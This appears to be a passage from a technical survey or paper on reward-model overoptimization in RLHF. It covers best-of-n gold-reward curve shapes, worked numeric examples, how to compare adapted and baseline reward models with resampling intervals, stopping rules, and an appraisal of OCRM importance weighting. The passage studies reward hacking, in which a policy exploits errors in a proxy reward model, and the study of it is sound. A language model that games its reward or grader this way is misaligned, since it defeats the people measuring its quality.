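Each value of n gives a different weighted average of Q, and the weight moves towards the top as n grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this relationship to derive four possible shapes from the slope of Q at its two ends:

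| Shape | Slope of Q at the lowest ranks | Slope of Q at the highest ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Gain, then loss ("reward hacking") | Positive | Negative |
| Immediate loss | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |
| Loss, then gain ("reward grokking") | Negative | Positive |

In their own illustration, Q is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so gold reward rises up to the 92nd percentile of proxy scores and then falls to zero at the top. On a scale where the best value of Q is 1, average gold reward is 0.19 at n = 1, peaks at 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and falls to 0.03 by n = 1,000. The peak is there because best-of-n depends mainly on about the top 1/n of responses, and Q declines over the top thirteenth.

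The condition at the highest ranks correctly predicts what happens at large n. The condition at the lowest ranks is less reliable because n starts at 1, where every rank has equal weight. If Q rose only over the bottom 1% and then fell, the table would predict a gain followed by a loss, but best-of-2 would already be worse than a random response. Gold reward rises from n = 1 to n = 2 only if the higher-scoring of two random responses is better on average than the other. Yano and colleagues point out that when answers are either right or wrong, right answers must outscore wrong ones more than half the time for this to happen.

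Gui and colleagues prove that the curve can have fewer turns than Q, but never more. Khalaf and colleagues state that it can turn at most once for any bounded gold reward, which is too strong. Suppose good responses are worth 1 and bad ones 0. If the top 0.01% of responses by proxy score are good, the next 0.99% bad, the next 49% good and the bottom half bad, average gold reward rises from 0.49 to 0.93 at best-of-6, falls to 0.05 near best-of-450 and recovers to 0.63 by best-of-10,000.

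They also looked for these shapes in public data, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt. The top eighth of responses by score was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a coding task. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear gain that peaked at best-of-2, then a loss. Three others selected worse programs from the first step, and the largest loss was 17 percentage points by best-of-32.

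A proxy can still fail under stronger optimization even if gold reward has only risen so far, because a defect confined to the top 0.1% of proxy scores has little effect on best-of-n sampling until n is in the hundreds.

### An example with five responses

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example small enough to compute exactly. The initial policy has only five possible responses, and two proxies score them.

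| Response | Initial probability | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average gold reward starts at 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare responses, d and e. As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy first shifts towards c, and gold reward rises to about 0.67. It then shifts towards d and e, and gold reward falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty in the example. With best-of-n, gold reward peaks at 0.68 at n = 8 and then declines towards 0.10, the gold reward of e.

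Proxy B's large error is on response a, which is worthless and already makes up half of all responses. Gold reward falls immediately, to 0.18 at best-of-2 and 0.05 at best-of-4. Because a is so common, the policy doesn't have to move far for this failure to occur. The two proxies would also look very different before optimization, since proxy A correctly ranks 94% of pairs of different responses from the initial policy and proxy B only 21%.

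KL divergence alone therefore can't show how much damage a proxy will do. In a second example from the same paper, three worthless responses are equally likely and the proxy overrates one by a point. Moving the policy 0.28 nats in one direction lowers the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15, while moving 0.013 nats in another raises it to 0.40.

### Which errors an adaptation has to fix

Proxy A can also serve as an unadapted baseline. Suppose one adaptation changes only A's score for response d, setting it to d's gold reward, and another does the same for response e.

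| Proxy | Pairs ranked correctly | Gold reward at n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (proxy A) | 94.1% | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| d corrected | 99.2% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| e corrected | 94.9% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Correcting d removes most of the ranking errors and looks far better up to about best-of-200. By best-of-1,000, its advantage over the baseline has almost disappeared, because e still has the top score. Correcting e barely changes accuracy, but its advantage over the baseline grows from 0.02 to 0.30. The value of an adaptation depends on whether the remaining errors are on the responses that optimization selects, and those responses change as optimization pressure increases.

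The gain from adaptation can also reverse at larger n. In the earlier example, right and wrong answers had mean scores of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25. Suppose adaptation raises the mean score of right answers to 1.2 but also widens the spread of wrong answers to 1.5, perhaps because the proxy no longer uses a feature that marked down some of the worst ones. The chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one rises from 73.4% to 74.7%, so the adapted proxy is better on held-out pairs and at best-of-2. But the highest-scoring wrong answer now catches up with the highest-scoring right one at about n = 18, down from about n = 3,000.

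## Comparing an adapted reward model with its baseline

The gap between the adapted proxy's gold-reward curve and the baseline's can easily be smaller than the noise in either curve, so the experiment should cancel out as much of that noise as possible.

### Setting up the comparison

For each of several random seeds, the experimenter trains a baseline proxy, an adapted proxy, and an oracle proxy that learns from the withheld target labels. Baseline and adapted proxies with the same seed should also share the order of their training data and the starting weights of their output layers, as far as the method allows.

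Under best-of-n, every proxy ranks the same pool of responses to the same prompts. At n = 1, the estimated gold reward is the pool's average for every proxy, so the difference between two proxies is exactly zero. At larger n, noise affects that difference only where the proxies select different responses.

Source and target prompts need separate curves because an average could hide an adaptation that improves Korean responses but worsens English ones. The English curves also help explain a Korean gain. If the adapted proxy leads by 0.08 in both languages, the method has probably improved the proxy in general and done little to address the domain shift itself.

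It's best to decide in advance which values of n matter, for example n = 4 for low optimization pressure and n = 1,000 for high, because with twenty points on a curve, some may favor the adapted proxy by chance. The software library in *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison in the experiment, including those a user might prefer not to report.

### Putting intervals on the difference

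Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a larger population and recommends comparing two models question by question. Here the questions are prompts. If a and b are the gold rewards of the adapted and baseline selections on each of P prompts, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{P}}$$

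Some prompts get higher gold rewards than others under any proxy, and that variation cancels in the difference. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of prompts. (Miller's own example puts the reduction at a third, but its figures imply a half.)

A pool of 500,000 responses to 500 prompts counts as 500 observations in this comparison, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent. Translations of the same prompt should be grouped too. On MGSM, a set of mathematics questions in many languages, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 percentage points when treating each translation as independent and 1.62 when grouping translations of the same question.

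Prompts are only one source of uncertainty. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), rerunning one training recipe with new seeds produced roughly twice as much variation as the sampling error that researchers usually quote. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, introduced a resampling method that covers both sources. Applied to gold-reward curves, it has four steps:

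1. Draw as many seeds as there are in the experiment, with replacement.
2. Draw as many prompts as there are, also with replacement.
3. Average the adapted proxy's lead over these seeds and prompts at every n, using the same draws for both proxies.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results at each n as the interval.

None of this needs new training or new gold scores. If several reinforcement-learning runs use the same reward model, the experimenter averages over those runs within each resample.

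Sellam and colleagues show that leaving out one source of variation can change the conclusion. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, an early language model, with 25 trained copies for each method and a test covering 60 occupations. Resampling copies and occupations together gave a p-value of 0.132. Resampling only the copies gave 0.005, which would have looked like a clear difference, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053.

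*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which trains models on long-running records of people and households, reports a similar case. A gain of 0.0037 had an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075 when the analysis averaged over five seeds before resampling. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to between −0.0031 and 0.0128, and the paper reports no effect.

Five seeds are still very few. If all k seeds favor the adapted proxy, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2/2ᵏ, which is 0.125 for four seeds, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six, so the test needs at least six seeds to pass the usual 5% threshold. Resampling the seeds doesn't solve this, because the resulting interval is too narrow. With five seeds, the middle 95% of resampled averages spans about 37% less than the standard t interval. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), which had only four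 seeds, reports every seed's result beside the intervals, so that readers can tell a uniform shift from an average driven by one run. On a plot of the difference curve, a thin line for each seed would show the same thing.

The verdict depends on two intervals, one for the adapted proxy's lead over the baseline at high optimization pressure and one for the change in that lead between low and high pressure. Both should come from the same resamples. Suppose the adapted proxy clearly leads at n = 4.

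- The gain reverses if the interval for the lead at n = 1,000 is entirely below zero.
- It shrinks if the interval for the change is entirely below zero but the interval for the lead at n = 1,000 is not.
- It survives if the lead at n = 1,000 is clearly positive and there is no clear decline.

Any other result is inconclusive. For example, a lead that is significant at n = 4 but not at n = 1,000 has not necessarily shrunk, because the estimate at n = 1,000 may be noisier.

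### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three proxies follow the best-of-n formula R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the nominal KL divergence. The baseline has α = 1.0 and β = 0.20, the adapted proxy has α = 1.2 and β = 0.32, and the oracle has α = 1.3 and β = 0.18. Compared with the baseline, the adapted proxy's R rises faster at first but curves downward more sharply.

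| n | Baseline | Adapted | Oracle | Adapted proxy's lead | Share of the oracle's advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.670 | 0.754 | 0.922 | 0.083 | 33% |
| 16 | 0.988 | 1.038 | 1.431 | 0.051 | 11% |
| 64 | 1.147 | 1.122 | 1.745 | −0.025 | −4% |
| 256 | 1.223 | 1.104 | 1.954 | −0.119 | −16% |
| 1,000 | 1.249 | 1.026 | 2.096 | −0.223 | −26% |

The last column divides the adapted proxy's lead over the baseline by the oracle's lead over the baseline. The curves cross where the extra rise equals the extra bend:

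$$d = \frac{\alpha_{\text{adapted}} - \alpha_{\text{baseline}}}{\beta_{\text{adapted}} - \beta_{\text{baseline}}} = \frac{0.2}{0.12} \approx 1.67$$

This is 2.8 nats, or about n = 43.

A paper that tested only n = 16 would report that adaptation raised gold reward by 0.051 and recovered a ninth of the oracle's advantage. Both statements would be true, but they wouldn't show that the adapted proxy's lead over the baseline was widest near n = 4 and was already shrinking by n = 16. A developer who read the paper and ran best-of-1,000 with the adapted proxy would get 0.223 less gold reward than with the baseline, a loss more than four times the reported gain.

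The reversal is also easier to detect than the gain. Suppose the difference between the two selections has a standard deviation of 0.8 across prompts at every n. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.12 at n = 16, and variation between seeds would widen it. At n = 1,000 the interval runs from −0.29 to −0.15. Detecting the lead at n = 16 with 80% probability would take about 1,900 prompts, while detecting the deficit at n = 1,000 would take about 100.

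### Which summary answers which question

| Measure | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference at a fixed n | Which proxy is better for someone who will use this n? | Adapted at 16, baseline at 1,000 |
| Peak against peak | Which proxy can achieve more if someone stops at the best point? | Baseline, 1.25 to 1.125 |
| Crossing point | How much optimization can the adapted proxy take before the baseline becomes the better choice? | About n = 43 |
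| Slope after the peak | How costly is it to go too far? | One unit of d past the peak costs 0.32 for the adapted proxy and 0.20 for the baseline |
| Share of the oracle's advantage recovered | How much of the loss from domain shift has the adaptation repaired? | 33% at n = 4, −26% at n = 1,000 |

These measures can rank proxies differently without being inconsistent. The adapted proxy is the better choice here for someone who can sample only 16 responses per prompt, although its peak is lower.

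Measured peaks are biased upward because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to chance. Choosing the best n on half the prompts and measuring gold reward on the other half removes most of this bias. A peak can also require too many responses to reach. The adapted proxy peaks at about n = 90 and the baseline at about 1,400, but reaching the oracle's peak would take about 1.25 million responses per prompt. In that case, it is fair to compare the best values within the tested range and report which curves were still rising.

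The crossing point is very sensitive to the fit. If the adapted proxy's β were 0.30 instead of 0.32, the curves would cross near n = 147, and at 0.34 they would cross near n = 20. The crossing point therefore needs its own interval, which the experimenter can get by finding the crossing in every resample. In some resamples the curves won't cross, and the share of these is worth reporting too.

For the slope, the best-of-n formula implies that a curve has fallen by βx² at a distance x past its peak. Measures that need no formula are safer when the formula fits the curve badly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the drop from the best true reward on the path to the true reward at maximum pressure. Up to n = 1,000, this drop is 0.10 for the adapted proxy and zero for the baseline.

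A similar comparison is possible for training runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains policies on scores from written grading criteria, reports each run's peak gold score and its average gold score over steps 400 to 600. Comparing the two shows how much of the peak performance lasted. In one medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

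The share of the oracle's lead over the baseline that the adapted proxy achieves doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of the gold scale, so it is easier to compare across experiments than a percentage of gold reward. It becomes erratic when the oracle barely beats the baseline, so it should be reported only when the oracle's lead is clearly positive. It can also fall while the adapted proxy's lead grows. If the proxy's lead rises from 0.05 to 0.10 while the oracle's rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the share drops from 50% to 25%.

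### Stopping without gold scores

A peak is only worth having if the developer can stop there, and real training has no gold curve to show where it is.

A second reward model can provide a rough substitute. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes policies that trained on one reward model while another, built from separate data, scored them. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) applies the same check to best-of-n. Its experimenters trained two models on separate sets of 10,000 examples, selected responses with the first, and tracked the gap between the two models' scores up to n = 256. A stopping rule can build on this:

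1. Split the source-domain pairs into two halves, with no prompt in both. Train the proxy on one half and a checker on the other, using the same method.
2. Put the checker's scores on a fixed scale, with the initial policy's responses to target prompts averaging 0.
3. Raise the pressure against the proxy in stages, and record the checker's average score at each stage.
4. Stop once this average has fallen k times in a row, and go back to the stage before the first fall.

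The last step follows *EvalStop* (2026), which proposes it for RLHF jobs on shared computing clusters. A larger k gives fewer false alarms. If true quality is flat and the errors are independent, four successive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of falling three times in a row. Under best-of-n, neighboring points share responses, so a run of falls is weaker evidence. The stages should then be far apart, and resampling the prompts can show whether the fall is real.

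This rule needs no gold scores or target labels, but it will tend to stop too late. The proxy and the checker probably share some errors, as members of an ensemble do, so the checker's average score may keep rising after gold reward starts to fall. The checker also uses half of the training pairs. Both proxies in the comparison should use the rule, each with a checker built by the same method as the proxy, because a developer who adopted that method would have no better checker.

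The gold model then scores the outcome. Suppose the rule stops both proxies in the worked example at n = 256. The developer would get a gold reward of 1.104 from the adapted proxy and 1.223 from the baseline, so the adaptation would lower gold reward by 0.119. Gold reward at the stopping point is the most practical summary because it doesn't assume knowledge that a developer lacks.

There is some evidence that stopping without gold scores can work. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a statistical detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. With GPT-4 as the judge, that policy had a higher win rate than one trained to the end with a KL penalty.

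A simpler option is to fix the KL budget in advance and let it grow with log M, as Aouad and colleagues advise. Their formula also includes p, the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, which nobody knows for a real dataset, so the advice is more useful for adjusting an existing budget than for setting the first one. If importance weighting leaves the equivalent of 1,500 pairs out of 50,000, and the budget grows one for one with log M, the adapted proxy's budget should be 3.5 nats smaller than the baseline's.

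Khalaf and colleagues offer a compromise, in which a single sample of true rewards is enough to choose n. With Q(u) again the average gold reward at proxy rank u, they solve

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the gold-reward curve at n, so the solution is the n where the curve peaks, if the curve turns only once. A few hundred human ratings might supply the sample. But if those ratings come from the target domain, the adaptation now uses target labels, and the baseline should get the same ratings.

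Stopping early can also sacrifice reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested a cautious stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent must cross. The rule requires an upper limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can differ, expressed as an angle between two vectors. It stops optimization when a further change in the policy would gain so little proxy reward that, given this limit, the true reward could fall. The rule prevented every drop in true reward, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

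### Confounds

An adapted proxy may train on extra text, run for more steps or get more careful tuning than its baseline, and these differences can easily look like an effect of adaptation. The baseline should get the same number of steps and the same tuning effort. For importance weighting, a useful control is a third proxy trained with the same weights shuffled at random among the training pairs. The shuffled weights have the same spread but carry no information about the target domain. If this proxy's curve matches the adapted proxy's, any benefit from the original weights didn't come from correcting the domain shift.

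Under a KL penalty, the two proxies need a common reward scale, which the experimenter should set using the initial policy's responses to target prompts. Suppose the target prompts are Korean but the scores are standardized on English responses, so that both proxies have a standard deviation of 1 in English. If the baseline's standard deviation is also 1 on Korean responses but the adapted proxy's is 0.25, the penalty is effectively four times as strong for the policy trained on the adapted proxy. The experimenter should standardize by the spread among responses to the same prompt, because the policy can't learn from score differences between prompts.

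Low reward spread can slow training even without a penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model barely separates the responses a policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. In some of its experiments, a proxy with higher variance produced a better policy than the true reward did. An adapted proxy may therefore look robust after 400 steps only because its policy has hardly moved, and a policy trained on the oracle can trail for the same reason. The plot against KL divergence helps to identify these cases.

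Every run should start from the same initial policy and measure KL divergence from it. Razin and colleagues also prove that the reward model that works best for one initial policy can be a poor choice for another. Wolf and colleagues found that the choice of starting policy strongly affected later overoptimization in repeated rounds of RLHF. If the adaptation also fine-tunes the policy on Korean text, the experimenter needs to test all four combinations of old and new policy with old and new proxy. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the effect of the new policy from the effect of the new proxy.

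Finally, the range of n can be too small. In the worked example, a pool of 64 responses reaches past the crossing, but the deficit there is only 0.025 and would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 responses per prompt and Aouad and colleagues used 8,192, either of which would have been enough. The range should extend at least to the optimization pressure developers will apply in practice. Best-of-n may not reach that pressure for a proxy meant for reinforcement learning.

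## Testing importance-weighted reward models

Ackermann and colleagues ran a detailed gold-reward test of importance weighting applied to policy-induced shift. During reinforcement learning, they retrained the reward model on its original preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to write. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), clearly beat ordinary PPO on gold reward. But the weights were so close to 1 that most of the gain probably came from other parts of the method.

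### The weight for one pair

Importance weighting estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another. If the data come from $P_0$ but the distribution of interest is $P_1$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\frac{P_1}{P_0}\,\ell\right]$$

so an example that is three times as likely under $P_1$ gets a weight of 3.

A labelled pair comes about in three steps: someone draws a prompt, a policy writes two responses, and a judge picks the better one. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps for the current policy π, and dividing by the same product for the initial policy $\pi_0$, gives

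$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi(y_l|x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l|x)}{P(x)\,\pi_0(y_w|x)\,\pi_0(y_l|x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}$$

The prompt's and the judge's probabilities cancel because both policies answer the same prompts and the judge applies one standard to all responses. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the ratio always exists, and the developer can compute it without new responses or labels. The reward model then trains on its usual loss multiplied by w.

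### Why more data don't repair the unweighted fit

An invented example shows what the weights are for. Suppose responses are 100, 200 or 300 words long, with true rewards of 3, 4 and 3. The reward model can learn only one number, the reward k for each extra 100 words, so it can't represent a peak at 200. The initial policy writes the three lengths 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. A later policy, which has learned to write longer responses, writes them 10%, 45% and 45% of the time.

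| Pair | Judge's choice | Share of initial policy's pairs | Share of later policy's pairs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words | 200 words, 73% of the time | 40.5% | 9% | 0.22 |
| 200 and 300 words | 200 words, 73% of the time | 9% | 40.5% | 4.5 |
| 100 and 300 words | Either, equally often | 9% | 9% | 1 |

(The remaining pairs have equal lengths and don't affect k.)

With unlimited unweighted data from the initial policy, k settles at +0.35. The reward model therefore still favors length when most of the later policy's choices are 200 against 300 words, where longer is worse. The weighted fit gives k = −0.35, which is right for those choices but wrong for 100 against 200 words. Weighting finds the best straight line for the current policy, but no straight line can rank both pairs correctly.

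A reward model that could learn a curve would get all three comparisons right when trained on either policy's data, so weights would only make its estimates noisier. The case for OCRM therefore depends on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the judge's preferences. That is plausible for a small proxy copying a large gold model, but nobody can directly observe how misspecified a given proxy is.

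### What exact weights cost

Weighted averages are noisy when a few examples carry most of the weight. A standard measure is the effective sample size, N divided by the average of w², which estimates how many equally weighted pairs would give the same precision. In the example, the average of w² is 6.2. A dataset of 278,496 pairs, the number Ackermann and colleagues used, would have an effective sample size of about 45,000, even though the policy has moved only 0.53 nats.

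The loss grows exponentially with KL divergence. The average of w² over the initial policy's pairs equals the average of w over the current policy's pairs, and by Jensen's inequality this is at least $e^{2K}$, where K is the KL divergence per response. Therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}} \le N e^{-2K}$$

At a KL divergence of 3 nats, 278,496 importance-weighted pairs have an effective sample size of at most 690. This limit falls to 13 at 5 nats and to less than one beyond 6.3 nats. PPO policies go much further than that, and one plot in the paper has a KL axis that runs to 80 nats.

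The paper's error bound tells a similar story. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weighted fit, $\theta^*$ the best fit to the current policy's pairs, and L the loss on those pairs. If no weight exceeds W and no pair's loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L(\tilde\theta) - L(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

$\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well reward models of this kind could fit random labels on N pairs. It shrinks as N grows, so for a fixed W the weighted fit approaches the best available one.

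W multiplies the whole bound. Both terms typically shrink with the square root of N, so offsetting a largest weight of 10 takes 100 times as many pairs. With 278,496 pairs and δ at 5%, the last term alone exceeds C once W passes 194, which makes the bound uninformative. A single pair can push W past 194 if each of its responses has become 14 times likelier. The bound covers only the fit of the reward model. As Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, a corrected reward model doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

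### The algorithm and a case in two dimensions

In theory, the reward model should be retrained after every policy update, which would be far too slow. OCRM works in stages instead:

1. Sample pairs from the initial policy, label them, and train a reward model with every weight equal to 1.
2. Run PPO against this reward model for k responses, normally 100,000.
3. Compute the probability of each original response under the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the original pairs with the new weights.
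4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts the score PPO should expect.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, stopping after PPO has run against m reward models.

With m = 2, the reward model is retrained once. The reference policy moves because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the current policy, so the penalty should keep the next stage close to that policy. A run with m = 3 took 653 minutes on eight A100 processors, compared with 549 for PPO.

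Ackermann and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem with one prompt, where each response is a point in a square. The true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units, too few to represent that surface. The initial policy is a normal distribution around the center. The first reward model ranked the initial policy's points accurately but became unreliable as the policy moved, so the policy's true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining the reward model with importance weights every 200,000 samples restored its accuracy near the current policy, and after three stages the policy came close to the best possible reward.

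Only this experiment used full weights, and its setting suits them unusually well. The initial policy's density in a corner of the square is still about a twenty-fifth of its density at the center, so the training data cover every region the policy might move to. Training data for fifty-word summaries can't cover the possible summaries nearly as well.

### Results with a gold model

The language-model experiments covered two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering short chatbot requests. Both used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork gold model. The table shows the share of responses that the gold model scored higher than the dataset's reference responses.

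| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | OCRM, m = 2 | OCRM, m = 3 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 3 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 1 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% | 1 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 1 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% | 1 |
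| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% | 1 |

Only the first row has three seeds, each with its own initial policy and set of pairs. The standard deviations across seeds are 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM with m = 3. OCRM's lead of 10.7 points therefore has a standard error of about 1.8, which makes it clear even with three seeds. The 2.2-point difference between m = 2 and m = 3 could be noise. The chatbot gains of about 3 to 4 points come from one run each and could be partly luck.

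In the three-seed experiment, OCRM and PPO are the same method for the first 100,000 responses. After the reward model was first retrained, OCRM's gold score kept rising while PPO's levelled off, so OCRM's lead grew with optimization pressure over the tested range. This is one of the better results for any method that changes the reward model during training. A longer run with one seed reached win rates of 74.4% at m = 4 and 74.9% at m = 5, so the improvement seems to stop there. Since PPO mostly reached a plateau, these experiments show that OCRM can raise a plateau but provide less evidence about whether it can prevent a collapse.

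Moving the KL reference also loosens the penalty, so Ackermann and colleagues checked whether PPO with a weaker penalty would do as well as OCRM. Lowering the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.03 improved PPO's gold score, but no setting they tried matched OCRM, either at equal KL divergence or at its best point. They ran this sweep after the main comparison, which used 0.05 for PPO, so the table understates what a tuned PPO could do. They didn't tune the coefficient for OCRM either.

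In another check, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as both labeller and final judge. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while OCRM won 62.9% with m = 2 and 70.4% with m = 3. OCRM's advantage therefore doesn't appear to be specific to the Skywork model. But this was a single run, and, as in the main experiments, the same model supplied the training labels and judged the results.

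### How much the weights contribute

Exact weights would have been unusable at these KL divergences, so Ackermann and colleagues shrank them in two ways. They compared the current policy with a mixture of both policies instead of with the initial policy alone, and they raised the result to a small power η:

$$w' = \left(\frac{P_1}{\alpha P_0 + (1-\alpha)P_1}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.001,\ \alpha = 0.9$$

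With α = 0.9 the ratio in brackets can't exceed 10, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002. Weights can fall further below 1, but not by much. Suppose two pairs have log-ratios of −100 and +100 nats, so one has become vastly rarer and the other vastly more common. The table shows their weights under each setting in the paper's sweep, along with the win rate from one run of OCRM with m = 2.

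| η | α | Weight at −100 nats | Weight at +100 nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 1.002 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.905 | 1.105 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.741 | 1.350 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.368 | 2.718 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 20.1 | 72.2% |
| PPO, for comparison | | | | 64.4% |

In the setting used for the main results, the second pair counts about 11% more than the first. At η = 0.03, it counts about 400 times as much, and the win rate is 2 points lower. The results show no trend with the strength of the weighting, and changing the seed produces differences of about 2 to 4 points. In the three-length example, the slope would reach zero at η = 0.5 and stay at +0.35, its unweighted value, at η = 0.001.

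Ackermann and colleagues discuss the flattening in an appendix, where they describe η = 0.001 as roughly a geometric mean of the per-token ratios. A geometric mean would be a sensible way to keep long responses from having extreme weights, but their chatbot responses have at most 106 tokens, and a geometric mean over that many needs an exponent of about 0.009. They also point out that the choice of η has a noticeable effect and that every value they tried beat PPO. But they report no run with η = 0, which sets every weight to exactly 1 and might have beaten PPO too.

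Their ablations, also with one seed each, show where much of the gain does come from:

| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO, resetting the value network and optimizer | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, m = 2 | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, m = 3 | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model, a change that doesn't involve importance weighting, produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained with m = 2 and 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained with m = 3. The appendix notes that another group independently proposed the same change as "reference resets" in a method called ProRL.

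That leaves between 1.1 and 4.2 points. The weights may account for some of this, but so may other differences. No ablation combined the new KL reference with the resets. Retraining may also help regardless of the weights. If the second reward model has a new seed, some of its errors are new, and the policy may no longer gain reward from flaws it had learned to exploit. Coste and colleagues found that proxies differing only in their seeds could behave quite differently under optimization.

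The results for k don't support the weighting explanation either. According to the theory, more frequent corrections should be better because the reward model would never be far out of date. But retraining every 10,000 responses did significantly worse than every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because the newly reset value network is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the side effects of a correction can outweigh its benefit.

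The missing control requires training two reward models after the first stage with the same new seed, one with the importance weights and one with every weight equal to 1, then continuing PPO from the same policy against each. This would take little compute. Each pair of runs shares its first stage, so six seeds would take about 64 hours on the same eight processors, going by the reported running times. The gold model could also be used to measure how accurately each reward model ranks the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues measured this in the two-dimensional case, but for language models they report only gold scores and win rates. Until someone runs this control, their results support OCRM as a whole but provide little evidence for importance weighting itself.

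### Other ways to keep up with the policy

OCRM uses reliable labels, but on responses the policy no longer writes. Other methods make different compromises.

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights each preference pair in DPO by the current policy's probability of both responses, without dividing by the probability under the policy that wrote them. To keep long responses from having negligible weights, it uses the average log-probability per token, then adjusts for how confident the policy is at each position. Ackermann and colleagues show that the unadjusted weight is a correct importance weight only if the original policy was equally likely to write every response. The shortcut has a practical justification, though, because the true ratio isn't available for the preference pairs Zhou and colleagues used, which were written by a mixture of models including GPT-4.

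Across five seeds, it raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for a Llama 3 model. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting by the preferred response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. A true importance weight treats the two responses symmetrically, so this pattern suggests that the weights help by changing how DPO pushes down bad responses, not just by correcting the distribution. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also uses importance sampling against overoptimization in DPO-type methods.

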